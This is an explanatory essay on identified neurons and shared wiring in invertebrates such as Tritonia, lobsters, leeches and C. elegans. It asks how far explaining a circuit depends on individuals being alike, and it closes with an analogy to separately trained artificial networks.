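# Identified neurons and wiring shared across individuals as preconditions for explaining neural circuits, in animals and in artificial networks

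## Identified neurons, shared wiring and the question they raise

An identified neuron is a single nerve cell that biologists can name, distinguish from every other cell in the same animal, and find again in other members of the species. Most known examples are in invertebrates such as sea slugs, leeches, crayfish, lobsters, insects and roundworms. Many of the best-understood neural circuits are also in these animals, and the two facts may be connected. Researchers can study the same identified neuron in many animals to work out what it does, and their account should apply to the whole species.

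Artificial neural networks raise a similar problem. Researchers can now explain what some parts of a trained network do, but two networks trained separately for the same task end up with different internal numbers, and it is not obvious that an explanation of one applies to the other. In both brains and artificial networks, the question is how far explanation depends on individuals being the same, and what has to be the same about them.

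### Neurons, synapses and circuits

A neuron is a cell that conducts electrical signals in a particular direction and passes them to other cells. Thin processes extend from its cell body, or soma. *Invertebrate neurophylogeny* (Richter, Loesel and colleagues, 2010), a glossary of anatomical terms, distinguishes dendrites, which receive input, from axons, which carry output to other neurons, muscles or glands. Many neurons signal with spikes, which are brief all-or-none electrical pulses, though some use only graded changes in voltage.

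Neurons communicate at synapses. At a chemical synapse, the first cell releases a transmitter, a substance that makes the second cell more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current flows directly from cell to cell. Synapses differ in strength, and one measure of strength is conductance, which is how readily a synapse passes current. Conductance also describes how readily a kind of ion channel in the cell's membrane passes current. Neuromodulators, such as serotonin, can change the strength of synapses from moment to moment.

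A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable job. The sea slug *Tritonia* has a small circuit for escaping predatory starfish, which it does by bending its whole body up and down for about a minute. Just three types of neuron on each side of the brain generate this rhythm, and an isolated brain in a dish still produces it after a shock to one nerve (Tamvacakis, Lillvis and colleagues, 2022, *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*). Biologists call such a group of neurons a central pattern generator, because it produces a rhythmic motor pattern without rhythmic input.

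A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and their synapses. White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) published the first connectome of a whole animal in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They traced the wiring of a one-millimetre roundworm through about 8,000 electron microscope prints, mostly by hand. The worm has 302 neurons, and the map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 junctions with muscle and 600 gap junctions. White and colleagues warned that the map could not be functionally complete, because some transmitters act at a distance, with no point of contact visible under a microscope.

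### Recognising the same cell twice

Biologists usually identify a neuron by several features at once. In *Mapping the ganglion*, a recorded recollection, Eric Kandel describes how his group studied the cells of a ganglion (a cluster of neurons) in the sea slug *Aplysia*. For each cell, they noted whether it was silent or fired in spontaneous bursts, what input it received, its position, its pigmentation and where its axons went. Most of the cells were unique, and the group could find them again "from preparation to preparation". The cells' large size helped, and the 2022 review *Use of an invertebrate animal model (Aplysia californica)* gives diameters of about 30 to 500 micrometres for their cell bodies. Biologists identify the *Tritonia* swim neurons by the position of the cell body, the anatomy, the transmitter and the firing pattern during the swim.

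A neuron with enough identifying features can still be recognised when one of them changes. In *Comparative Connectomics Reveals How Partner Identity, Location, and Activity Specify Synaptic Connectivity* (2021), researchers shifted a set of touch-sensitive neurons in fruit flies out of their normal place, which changed where the cells' endings lay. They could still identify every neuron from where its main process entered the tissue, how its branches grew and whether it projected to one side of the body or both.

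Connections are a more problematic mark of identity. The neurobiologist Theodore Bullock, in *Neural Integration at the Mesoscopic Level*, a paper based on a 1993 lecture, called connectivity the main criterion of identity. But if biologists identify a cell by its connections, the finding that it has the same connections in every animal is partly true by definition. It is a real discovery only when other marks, such as position, shape or transmitter, are enough to identify the cell, so that its connections could turn out to differ. Tamvacakis and colleagues think the neurons of sea slugs and snails meet this standard, because their identities are so clear that biologists do not mistake one cell for another when its properties or synapses change, and can therefore detect differences between individuals.

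### From curiosity to principle

For decades biologists knew of a few identifiable neurons and considered them oddities. Bullock (2000), in *Revisiting the Concept of Identifiable Neurons*, sorts these early cases into three classes. The first is giant neurons, which include the Mauthner cells of many bony fish, a single pair that triggers a startle response, and the giant nerve fibres of earthworms, crayfish, shrimp and squid. *The giant escape neurons of crayfish* (2022) credits George Johnson with the first detailed anatomy of the crayfish fibres, almost a century ago. He followed some of them from cell bodies in the brain to the last ganglion of the abdomen. The second class is the neurons of *Ascaris*, a large parasitic roundworm. In monographs published before 1910, Richard Goldschmidt showed that its central nervous system consistently has 162 neurons, in fixed positions. The third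 is the motor axons that supply the leg muscles of crabs and crayfish. In the 1930s and 1940s, Kees Wiersma found that each major muscle receives only two to six of these axons, and that he could tell them apart by their physiology and their effects on the muscle.

Goldschmidt identified the cells correctly but got the wiring wrong. His light microscope could not separate the processes inside a bundle, and he became convinced that they fused into one continuous network. Electron microscopy later refuted this. White and colleagues did not try to interpret his connection diagrams, though they kept some of his names for ganglia and sense organs.

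Biologists were slow to recognise that identifiable neurons are common. Bullock and Adrian Horridge published a two-volume treatise on invertebrate nervous systems in 1965 without suggesting it anywhere, an omission that Bullock later found "poignant". Much of the evidence came over the next ten years or so. Angélique Arvanitaki and Ladislav Tauc did especially important work on *Aplysia*, and others soon named cells in the garden snail. Identified cells in crayfish, locusts and leeches followed closely. In lobsters, the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons that controls movements of the stomach, overtook the nine-celled cardiac ganglion as a source of well-characterised cells. Dyes that spread inside a single neuron were crucial because they let researchers see the whole shape of a cell they had just recorded from. Bullock dates the recognition that such neurons are widespread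 to the mid and late 1970s and ranks it as "one of the major revolutions in neuroscience".

The prospect of complete circuits excited people. If the same cells recur in every animal, results from many animals can be combined into one diagram, which should explain the behaviour. This work produced a great many circuits, but explanations were harder to get. In 1980, Allen Selverston complained of how frustrating it was to account for the simple behaviour of the stomatogastric ganglion when the connections and properties of its neurons seemed almost completely known. *Mass Spectrometry of Single GABAergic Somatic Motorneurons Identifies a Novel Inhibitory Peptide* (2015) traces much of the difficulty to neuromodulators, which the wiring diagrams had left out.

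### Where identified neurons seem to be missing

In 2000 Bullock knew of no identifiable neurons, apart from giant or nearly giant ones, in flatworms, echinoderms (starfish and their relatives), prosobranch snails, bivalves, cephalopods, arachnids, earthworms and their close relatives, or vertebrates. Strangely, leeches have many identified neurons, while earthworms, also annelids, seemed to have hardly any. The same contrast appears between sea slugs and most other marine snails. Bullock could see no obvious advantage in having such cells or in lacking them, since both groups include very successful animals.

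As he suspected, some of these absences were gaps in the research. Ten years later Richter and colleagues could cite identified neurons in flatworms, and also in tunicates and lancelets, the closest invertebrate relatives of the vertebrates. The cells that biologists named first were mostly those large enough to see and penetrate with an electrode. Even in the leech, according to *Transgenesis enables mapping of segmental ganglia in the leech Helobdella austinensis* (2024), technical limits have made it hard to assess stereotypy, the degree to which cells, connections or their strengths are the same from one individual to the next, beyond the easily recognised "landmark" neurons. The famous identified neurons are therefore a biased sample, and they cannot by themselves show that a whole nervous system is the same, cell for cell, across individuals.

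The evidence is much better for *C. elegans*, because White and colleagues examined its whole nervous system and found the structure "essentially invariant". But related species can still differ from one another. In *Analysis of Nematode Ventral Nerve Cords Suggests Multiple Instances of Evolutionary Changes*, Han, Ficca and colleagues (2026) note that *C. elegans* and *Ascaris* each have about 300 neurons, nearly the same total, after some 350 million years of separate evolution. (Goldschmidt's 162 covered only the central nervous system.) However, they found that some other roundworm species had four times as many cells in the main nerve cord as *C. elegans*.

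Many neurons can be identified only as members of a cell type, a group of neurons that biologists treat as interchangeable because they share form, connections and other properties. A type may have one member or thousands. White and colleagues sorted the worm's 302 neurons into 118 classes. David King, a zoologist at Southern Illinois University, cites a 2024 fruit fly connectome with 8,453 types among roughly 140,000 neurons.

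### What has to be the same

The statement that two animals have "the same" circuit can mean at least four things, and they are worth keeping apart.

Two nervous systems can have the same cells, so that every neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. They can also have the same connections, so that counterpart cells form synapses with counterpart partners. Goldschmidt could be right about the cells and wrong about the connections, since matching cells can be wired differently. Han and colleagues cite comparisons of *C. elegans* with another roundworm, *Pristionchus pacificus*, which has a nearly identical number of neurons in the front part of its nervous system but shows large-scale rewiring. These comparisons are between species, so they don't show how much individuals of one species differ.

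Two animals with all the same synapses might still differ in how strongly each synapse acts, or in the conductances of the ion channels in each cell. A diagram of which cells connect to which does not show these differences. In *Tritonia*, for instance, Tamvacakis and colleagues report that one inhibitory synapse in the swim circuit varies in strength between animals that swim equally well.

Finally, two circuits may perform the same computation, meaning that they turn the same inputs into the same outputs by the same steps. Matching outputs alone are weak evidence of this, because different combinations of parts or parameter values can produce the same output. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, and it means that two animals can behave identically through partly different mechanisms. Whether two sets of steps count as the same depends on how finely one describes them, and there is probably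 no single right level of detail.

### Two senses of "precondition"

Calling identified neurons a precondition for explaining circuits can mean one of two things. The claim may be about evidence, that researchers could not have collected the data without cells they could find again, or about scope, that an explanation would apply only to the animal studied if individuals were not alike.

The worm connectome shows how the claims differ. White and colleagues pieced together their "canonical" nervous system from four overlapping series of sections, one of them from a male, rather than tracing one worm from end to end. They could join the pieces because the structure was constant enough for them to recognise the same cells and processes where two series overlapped. In this case, sameness was a precondition for the evidence. Better microscopy could remove that need by making it practical to map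 a single worm completely, but the map would leave open whether other worms were wired the same way.

Having the same cells in every individual may also turn out to matter for gathering evidence but much less for how widely an explanation applies. If the same computation recurs across individuals, an explanation of it could apply to a whole species even though no cell can be matched from one individual to another. Identified neurons would then have made the research much easier without being part of the reason the explanation is general.

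Bullock also saw identified neurons as a way to decide which properties to model. Nobody can model every property of a neuron, so researchers must guess which ones matter. He suggested, as an approximation, that the properties that vary between specimens are likely to be less important. By his account, few had deliberately tried this. The rule is sensible, but using it means assuming that a difference with no visible effect under ordinary conditions has no effect under others.

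### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function assembled from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant *b*, and applies a simple fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The output *a* is the unit's activation. The weights are loosely analogous to synaptic strengths in a brain, but a unit has no shape, transmitter or ion channels.

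A network's weights start at random values, and a training program adjusts them in small steps, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors. One complete training from a random start is called a training run. The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If engineers change only the seed, they get a second network of the same design that has different weights but may do its job about as well.

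Researchers who try to explain such networks often look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a passage of text being in French. The activations of a layer with 1,000 units are 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in that space, meaning a pattern across many units. A circuit, as in animals, is a set of connected units that together do an identifiable job.

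The two senses of "precondition" apply differently to artificial networks. Researchers can read every weight and activation in a single network, copy it exactly and repeat an experiment on it as often as they like, so they hardly need a second network to collect evidence about the first. They still need to know whether their findings hold for other networks. Two training runs of one design produce networks with the same number of units and the same layout of possible connections, because the engineers fixed both in advance, but this does not give any unit in one network a counterpart in the other. A cell's position in a ganglion helps identify it, but a unit's position in an ordinary layer does not, because swapping two units along with all their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Any counterparts therefore have to be found by what they do. Universality is the claim that such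 counterparts exist because separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits.

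## Recording from the same neuron in many animals

A researcher working on a small ganglion can usually keep electrodes in only a few cells at once, and the tissue survives in a dish for only a limited time. A wiring diagram of the whole ganglion therefore has to combine results from many animals. Bullock attributed the success of this work to the consistent properties of identifiable neurons, which "allow cumulative study of many preparations" (a preparation is the piece of nervous system removed or exposed for one experiment).

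### From a named cell to a working model

A researcher first has to find the cell. Researchers can unambiguously identify each kind of motor neuron in a crab's stomatogastric ganglion by the nerves its axon travels through and the stomach muscles it reaches, according to *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* (2021). The researcher pushes a fine glass electrode into a cell body, places other electrodes on the nerves, and looks for the nerve that carries a spike each time the cell fires. Some cells also have distinctive electrical activity. Bucher Lab's *The Homarus americanus STG Guide*, a manual for recognising lobster neurons, describes one cell with "scraggly" spikes. This cell starts spikes separately on its left and right sides, and the two don't quite coincide when they reach the cell body.

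Next, the researcher records from two named cells at once, makes one fire and watches for a response in the other. An inhibitory synapse usually appears as a small dip in the second cell's voltage after each spike in the first. Reversing the roles tests for a connection in the other direction. *Does Epileptiform Activity Represent a Failure of Neuromodulation* points out that a researcher can in principle do this for every pair in the stomatogastric ganglion. However, the electrode can enter only the cell body, not the fine branches.

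A response in the second cell may come through a third, unrecorded cell rather than directly from the first. The neurobiologist Eve Marder reviews the standard checks in *Roles for electrical coupling in neural circuits* (1984). Low calcium in the bath blocks chemical transmission, so a response that persists is probably electrical. High calcium makes neurons harder to fire, so an intermediate cell is less likely to pass the signal on. The delay between spike and response also helps distinguish direct from indirect connections, because each extra chemical synapse lengthens it.

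These checks can all fail when the intermediate cell has an electrical synapse with one of the other two. In the leech, researchers had thought that touch-sensitive cells connected directly to a neuron called the S cell. The connection persisted in high magnesium, which blocks chemical synapses. But when Muller and Scott (1981) filled both cells with a tracer, they found that the two made no contact. A pair of small neurons linked them, and killing that pair eliminated the connection.

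Killing a cell is therefore a separate step, and it also shows what the cell does for the circuit. Researchers can sometimes silence a neuron temporarily by passing current into it, but this is often impractical or too weak to be conclusive. Muller and Scott injected a protein-digesting enzyme, which takes 12 to 24 hours to kill a neuron. In 1979, Miller and Selverston introduced a technique that takes less than an hour. They filled a lobster neuron with the dye Lucifer Yellow and shone intense blue light on the ganglion, which killed the dye-filled cell. The technique works best in ganglia without pigment, and it can remove a single cell only if the dye does not leak into neighbours through gap junctions.

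Finally, the researcher writes equations for the cells and synapses, puts in the measured values, and compares the output with the rhythm of the real circuit. A mismatch means that something in the model is wrong or missing. If the model reproduces the rhythm, its parts are sufficient to produce it, given the model's assumptions, though the animal might still produce it in another way.

### The arithmetic of pooling

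The lobster's stomatogastric ganglion has about 30 neurons, and each could form a synapse onto any of the other 29, so there are 30 × 29 = 870 directed pairs to test. If each preparation yields recordings from three neurons, each of them is tested with only two of its 29 possible partners, so every neuron has to appear in 15 preparations. The minimum for the whole ganglion is therefore 30 × 15 ÷ 3 = 150 preparations. Testing each pair in five animals would take more than 700.

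These figures also assume that the researcher can choose which cells to record from. If the electrodes hit three cells at random in each preparation, recording every pair at least once would take nearly a thousand preparations on average. Testing every pair is hopeless for whole nervous systems. Bullock roughly guessed that a lobster has 20,000 kinds of neuron, which would make about 400 million directed pairs of kinds.

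Above all, researchers must be able to match cells between animals to combine their results into one circuit diagram. Otherwise, 150 preparations would give 150 separate fragments of three cells each. These would show how common inhibitory synapses are, or how often two cells inhibit each other. But researchers couldn't join the fragments, because they couldn't tell whether the cell that received inhibition in one animal was the cell that started the rhythm in the next.

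Researchers can sometimes match types of neuron across animals instead of single cells. The ganglion has 26 to 30 neurons depending on the species, and *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* lists several types with more than one member in the crab *Cancer borealis*: two PD neurons, two LPG, five PY and four GM. If a diagram shows each of these types as one node, the 13 cells become four nodes. A ganglion of 26 cells then has 17 nodes, and the number of directed pairs falls from 650 to 272. However, the diagram no longer shows any differences in wiring between individual PY neurons.

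Pooling also assumes that the animals have the same connections. Suppose that half the animals have a synapse from cell A to cell B, and the other half have one from C to D instead. Testing the two pairs in different animals could put both synapses into the diagram, which would describe a circuit that no animal has. Repeating the tests would reveal that each synapse is sometimes missing, but someone would have to record from all four cells in the same animal to discover that the two never occur together. A pooled diagram is therefore fairly weak evidence that individuals share a whole circuit, even when each connection in it has been found many times.

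### What one wrong name does

If the researcher misidentifies one cell in a three-cell preparation, four of the six tests go into the diagram under the wrong name, because four of the directed pairs include that cell. Repeating the experiment will expose occasional mistakes, but a regular confusion between two similar cells is much harder to detect. Suppose A inhibits B, and C looks like A but has no effect on B. A researcher who mistakes C for A in three animals out of ten will conclude that A inhibits B in 70% of animals. The error looks like a real difference between individuals. The researcher can't correct it by rejecting those three cells for lacking the synapse, because that would make the connection part of how A is identified.

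In the lobster, the AM neuron can be mistaken for a PY neuron. AM drives muscles in a different part of the stomach and does not belong to the circuit that produces the fast stomach rhythm. But Bucher Lab warns that in the isolated ganglion, AM always fires at the same point in the cycle as the PY neurons. Anyone who identified cells by timing alone would count AM as an extra PY neuron and wrongly add all its connections to the circuit.

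A neuron's position can also be a misleading guide to its identity. The Retzius cells are a pair of large neurons that serve as landmarks in leech ganglia. *Transgenesis enables mapping of segmental ganglia in the leech Helobdella austinensis* reports that these cells were arranged atypically in 7 of 48 ganglia, one of which had three large cells in the compartment that normally holds two. The number of neurons in a ganglion ranged from 249 to 382. The researchers recognised the Retzius cells only by their large nuclei, whereas a physiologist could also use their electrical behaviour. Physiologists also worked out most of the known circuits in a different leech. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a single feature to identify a neuron.

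Römer (2021), in *Neurophysiology goes wild*, recalls that in early work on locust hearing, researchers sorted interneurons (neurons that connect other neurons) into types only by their responses to tones. They photographed three to five responses from a cell and published one they considered typical, so readers never saw the variation. The search for identified neurons began in earnest only when researchers could record from inside a cell and then stain it.

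### The swim generator of *Tritonia*

The three types of neuron behind the escape swim of *Tritonia* are the dorsal swim interneurons (DSIs), cerebral neuron 2 (C2) and the ventral swim interneuron (VSI). Each side of the brain has three DSIs, one C2 and one VSI. With three types, there are only six directed pairs to test. The cells are also large enough to survive repeated penetration by electrodes. Tamvacakis and colleagues report that researchers can follow one neuron for days and have made hundreds of recordings from the same neuron in different animals.

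Peter Getting worked out the direct connections by recording from pairs of these cells, and published the network in 1981. In outline, the DSIs excite C2, and both fire while the animal bends upwards. C2 also excites VSI, but with a delay, partly because the same synapse has an inhibitory component. VSI fires during the downward bend and inhibits the DSIs and C2. When VSI stops firing, the DSIs and C2 start again.

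Getting then built a model from the measured properties of the cells and their connections. A version is available in the online archive ModelDB as *Classic model of the Tritonia Swim CPG (Getting, 1989)*. The model produced the rhythmic bursting, so these cells and synapses are sufficient for the pattern. This is about as close as the method has come to a complete explanation.

Even so, the diagram leaves out an important effect of serotonin, which the DSIs release and which strengthens the synapses made by C2 and VSI during the swim. Tamvacakis and colleagues cite later simulations suggesting that the network cannot produce its rhythm without this effect. If so, a list of connections with fixed strengths does not fully describe the mechanism. Getting's model may have worked because its values already reflected a circuit affected by serotonin, though this is only a guess.

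Another experiment on *Tritonia* shows why stimulating a cell cannot replace removing it. *Control of a fixed action pattern by single, central neurons* describes a pair of identified neurons called CeW that fire just before each bend of the body. Brief stimulation of one CeW neuron was enough to set off one or more complete swim cycles, but the swim might well go ahead without that neuron. One of the general lessons Bullock draws from work on identified neurons is that a cell can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it.

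### The pyloric circuit

The stomatogastric ganglion produces two rhythms. The gastric mill rhythm repeats about every 5 to 15 seconds and moves the gastric mill's three teeth, which grind food. The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second and moves the pylorus, which filters food on its way to the midgut.

The single anterior burster (AB) neuron and the two pyloric dilators (PDs) set the rhythm. Strong electrical synapses join the three, so they fire together in bursts. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* explains that these neurons inhibit the lateral pyloric (LP) and pyloric (PY) neurons, which therefore fire out of phase with them. When the inhibition wears off, LP recovers first and PY follows, and then AB and the PDs fire again. The chemical synapses among these cells are all inhibitory, so the order of firing depends on how quickly each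 cell recovers.

Because AB and the two PDs fire together, they looked like three versions of the same cell. Miller and Selverston used their dye and light to kill them separately. When they killed both PDs in a ganglion cut off from outside input, AB kept bursting. When they killed AB, the PDs fired steadily instead of in bursts. The rhythm therefore starts with AB. This conclusion depends especially directly on pooling results across animals. Killing a cell is irreversible, so the ganglion that had lost its AB and the one that had lost its PDs had to come from different animals.

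Marder and her colleague Judith Eisen then used the same technique to compare the isolated cells in more detail. Marder reports the results, together with those of Miller and Selverston:

| | AB without the PDs | PDs without AB |
|---|---|---|
| Firing with no outside input | bursts | steady firing |
| Transmitter | glutamate | acetylcholine |
| Inhibition of other cells | fast | slow |
| Response to dopamine | larger, faster bursts | voltage falls, so firing is less likely |
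| Response to serotonin | larger, faster bursts | none |
| Response to pilocarpine, a drug that mimics acetylcholine | larger, faster bursts | long, slow bursts |

The experiments also exposed two mistakes in the accepted wiring diagram. A motor neuron called VD was inhibited whenever AB and the PDs fired, and researchers had assumed that the PDs inhibited it. Eisen and Marder (1982) killed AB and found that the PDs no longer affected VD. When they killed the PDs instead, AB still inhibited VD. The PDs had seemed to inhibit VD only because current from them spread into AB, which released the transmitter that inhibited VD.

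The other mistake was about which cell receives a synapse. Spikes in LP briefly lowered the voltage of both AB and the PDs, so researchers had drawn a synapse onto each. After Eisen and Marder killed the PDs, LP had no effect on AB. LP synapses onto the PDs, not AB, and the effect reaches AB as current through the gap junctions. This matters because AB largely sets the speed of the rhythm, and all feedback from the rest of the pyloric circuit has to reach it through its electrical connections with other cells.

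In both cases the researchers knew exactly which cells they were recording from. This allowed them to assemble a diagram, but the diagram was still wrong.

### Reflexes and rhythms in leeches and *Aplysia*

The leech offers another way to pool results, because its ganglia repeat along the body. *Neuronal control of swimming in the medicinal leech* (1978) describes four identified interneurons, cells 123, 28, 27 and 33, that appear to generate the swimming rhythm. They have counterparts on both sides of nearly every ganglion in the nerve cord, and their connections form a chain of rings from segment to segment. A researcher can therefore combine results from different segments as well as from different animals, provided that the counterparts are alike. The connections accounted "reasonably well" for how these cells drive the motor neurons.

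Two neurons called HN(3), one on each side, connect the left and right halves of the leech's heartbeat circuit. When Peterson (1983) killed one of them, the two halves lost their coordination, which showed that no other connection maintained it.

In *Aplysia*, Kandel's group studied a simpler behaviour, the withdrawal of the gill when something touches the siphon. They traced part of this reflex to identified sensory and motor neurons, and showed that repeated touches weaken the synapses between them. Because the cells were identified, they could compare the same kind of synapse in trained and untrained animals, though this comparison doesn't establish whether those cells account for most of the behaviour.

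### Why the diagrams did not explain enough

Selverston (1980), in *Are central pattern generators understandable?*, doubted that the techniques of the time would ever give a complete understanding of any but the simplest pattern generators. He thought the main obstacle was that researchers could not identify and characterise all the interneurons involved. This was much less of a problem in the stomatogastric ganglion, where the list of cells was nearly complete, but he was frustrated with that circuit too.

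Selverston's other complaints apply even where researchers know every cell. He said their descriptions were rarely detailed enough to test a specific model, so their explanations of mechanisms were ad hoc and usually wrong. The models made too many assumptions to add much, and he blamed the data for this more than the modellers. He proposed that researchers characterise every cell, specify the connections, and then analyse the nonlinear properties of the synapses, which an ordinary wiring diagram omits. A synapse is nonlinear if its effect is not proportional to its input, and the combined effect of several such synapses is hard to predict from a diagram.

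Some of the trouble probably came from mistakes about the circuit. Selverston wrote two years before Eisen and Marder corrected two synapses in the pyloric diagram, when researchers were only beginning to learn how different AB and the PDs are. His complaint is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for the view that a complete and correct diagram would not be enough.

The giant escape fibres of the crayfish connect to the motor neurons that flex the tail both directly and through another neuron, the segmental giant. A wiring diagram shows both routes, but their strengths also matter. Roberts and colleagues (1982) found that the direct route is weak and that nearly all the excitation reaches the motor neurons through the segmental giant. In the pyloric circuit, the conductances of the same identified cell also vary from one animal to another.

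The most important omission was neuromodulators. The table above shows that the PDs cannot burst on their own in plain saline but can in pilocarpine, so what a cell does depends on the chemicals around it. In a later review, *Modulation of circuits underlying rhythmic behaviors*, Selverston concluded that the idea of fixed, hard-wired circuits no longer applied, because neuromodulators can functionally rewire a pattern generator. Individual neurons can also take part in more than one circuit. Gutierrez and Grashow (2009), in *Cancer Borealis Stomatogastric Nervous System Dissection*, note that each cell in the crab's ganglion can join the pyloric rhythm, the gastric mill rhythm or both.

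More recent work has made the role of modulators look more complicated. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* reports that the pyloric network regains its rhythm after a prolonged loss of the modulators that normally reach it from other ganglia, so a circuit's dependence on a substance can evidently change over time. The effects of a modulator also depend on the state of the animal. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* reports that hormones linked to feeding adjust these effects in crabs.

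Matching the cells is therefore not enough to pool recordings, because two recordings from the same identified neuron may come from circuits in different states. Researchers working on *Tritonia* found that serotonin strengthened VSI's synapses in some animals and weakened them in others. According to Tamvacakis and colleagues, researchers took almost six years to discover that the result depended on how much VSI had just been firing.

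Still, neuromodulators are hardly an argument against identified neurons. Researchers found the differences between AB and the PDs by applying the same substances to the same cells in many animals, and they solved the puzzle about serotonin in the same way. Because they could find the same cells in each animal, they could pool their results, which made possible both the diagrams and most of the corrections. Explaining the circuit also required knowing the strengths of the connections, the dynamics of each cell and the state of the circuit, none of which follows from knowing which cell is which.

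### How many neurons take part

A more basic worry is that researchers may have studied the cells they could identify and missed most of the circuit. Wu, Cohen and Falk (1994) used optical recording to follow many neurons at once in the abdominal ganglion of *Aplysia*, with an array of detectors and a dye whose light signal changes with a cell's voltage. They found that many of the same neurons were active during several different behaviours. Researchers on a related project, summarised in the grant database Grantome, counted about 300 neurons active during two kinds of gill withdrawal, about 70% of them active in both. They suggested that the ganglion might contain one large distributed network. On that view, the few identified cells in the classic account of the reflex are a small part of the mechanism, and different behaviours may not have separate circuits.

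However, a neuron can be active during a behaviour without helping to generate it. *Tritonia* has more than 50 flexion neurons that fire in time with the swim, and the three neuron types in the generator drive them. Some fire on one cycle and not the next, and more of them fire if the animal has swum within the last few minutes. An optical recording of the whole brain would show dozens of active cells, but not all of them produce the rhythm. It is also unclear which of the active cells in the *Aplysia* recordings generate the behaviour, and only silencing or killing cells could settle this.

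Neurons that take part in several behaviours can still be identified. *Neural Network Analysis of Distributed Representations of Dynamical Sensory-Motor Transformations*, by Lockery, Fang and Sejnowski, describes leech interneurons that receive several kinds of sensory input, contact many motor neurons and help to coordinate several behaviours. The crab's stomach neurons switch between two rhythms, and each has a name or belongs to a named type. Neuromodulators are one way a shared network can produce different behaviours. Bullock accepted that much of the evidence pointed to circuits with "fuzzy membership", but he suspected that both discrete and distributed circuits exist.

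The *Aplysia* result is stronger evidence against pairwise recording than against the idea of identified neurons. A network of 300 cells has 89,700 directed pairs. At six pairs per preparation, testing each pair once would take nearly 15,000 preparations, even if every cell were identified, so pairwise recording could not realistically have shown how such a network works.

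## Comparing complete wiring diagrams between individuals

Researchers who record from a few cells at a time have to pool results from many animals, and they risk drawing a circuit that no animal has. A connectome avoids this risk because every cell and synapse in it comes from one individual. Researchers can also compare connectomes from several animals to test whether the wiring is the same in each, as pooling assumes.

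To make a connectome, researchers image a nervous system in thousands of very thin layers with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one image to the next. In large brains, software now does most of the tracing and people correct it, a step known as proofreading. Some mistakes remain. The software can attach a branch to the wrong cell or lose it, and it can miss a synapse or mark one that isn't there. If a synapse appears in one animal's connectome but not in another's, the animals may differ, or one of the maps may be wrong.

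Comparing the left and right sides of a single animal provides a baseline for comparing different animals. The two sides have the same genes and much the same history, so the differences between them indicate roughly how much variation comes from chance during development and from errors in the map. If two animals differ no more than the two sides of one animal do, their genes or experience aren't needed to explain the difference.

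### Eight worms with the same genes

Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, reconstructed the brains of eight genetically identical *C. elegans* worms, from a newly hatched larva to two young adults. They identified each neuron by its shape, the position of its cell body and the path of its processes, and not by its synapses, which would have made the comparison circular. They found a few anatomical surprises, such as two neurons in one worm that both ran round the right side of the brain, when they normally run round opposite sides. Every cell still had enough distinctive features for the researchers to identify it in every worm.

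Three people marked the chemical synapses independently, and the researchers kept only those that at least two had marked. Such precautions are necessary because annotation errors can look like large differences between animals. When Witvliet and colleagues checked a later re-annotation of one of White's original adult worms, they found that the annotators had marked only one of more than 50 synapses onto one head muscle.

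A worm's brain grows from about 1,300 synapses at birth to about 8,000 in the adult, so the researchers also had to separate growth from individual variation. They defined a connection as a pair of cells joined by at least one chemical synapse. They called a connection stable if it was present in at least seven of the eight worms and kept its relative strength. They called it developmentally dynamic if its number of synapses changed consistently with age by at least a factor of five. Variable connections followed no consistent trend and were missing from some worms.

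In the adults, about 43% of connections were stable, 14% were developmentally dynamic and 43% were variable. The variable connections held only 16% of the synapses because they were weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each, compared with 6.6 for stable connections.

Part of this contrast comes from the method. Of the 3,113 connections, the researchers classed 1,647 as variable from the start because they were weak (no more than two synapses in at least two worms) and differed between left and right, so the average strength of variable connections was bound to be low. But the amount of variation does not depend on this rule alone. When Witvliet and colleagues compared only adults, using their own two and White's original, about half of the connections still varied. Strength is also an imperfect guide to which connections recur, because some variable connections have many synapses, some stable ones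 have few, and no cut-off in synapse number removes only the variable ones.

White's group had called the worm's structure "essentially invariant". This still seems right for the cells and for which processes touch each other, but not for the synapses. Connections from motor neurons to muscles vary least, while the outputs of modulatory neurons vary most, perhaps because their chemicals spread, so the exact position of a synapse matters less. The comparison left out gap junctions, which the images did not show reliably, so it is unclear whether these electrical connections are more consistent.

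### The same neurons in another species

*Pristionchus pacificus* is a roundworm that preys on other roundworms and last shared an ancestor with *C. elegans* more than 100 million years ago. In *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species reveals patterns of nervous system evolution*, Cook, Kalinski and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the heads of two *P. pacificus* adults and compared them with ten *C. elegans* connectomes. They too identified cells without using synapses, and could still match the neurons of the two species almost one to one. The clearest exception is a pair called AVH, which *P. pacificus* lacks because the cell that would produce each AVH neuron dies before dividing.

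Individual worms vary so much that comparing one worm from each species would have exaggerated the difference between the species. Cook and colleagues counted a connection as shared only if all twelve animals had it, and as specific to one species only if every animal of that species had it and no animal of the other did. By this strict rule, species-specific connections make up on average 11% of a neuron's connections in *C. elegans* and 5% in *P. pacificus*, though nearly all neurons have some. Two *P. pacificus* specimens are still very few. A connection present in half of all *P. pacificus* worms would be missing from both specimens a quarter of the time, and could then look specific to *C. elegans*.

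Some of the matched cells have changed function. In *C. elegans*, the URB neurons send a long dendrite to the tip of the nose and appear to be sensory. In *P. pacificus*, they lack this dendrite and connect to the head muscles instead. Finding the same cell in another species therefore doesn't guarantee that it does the same thing.

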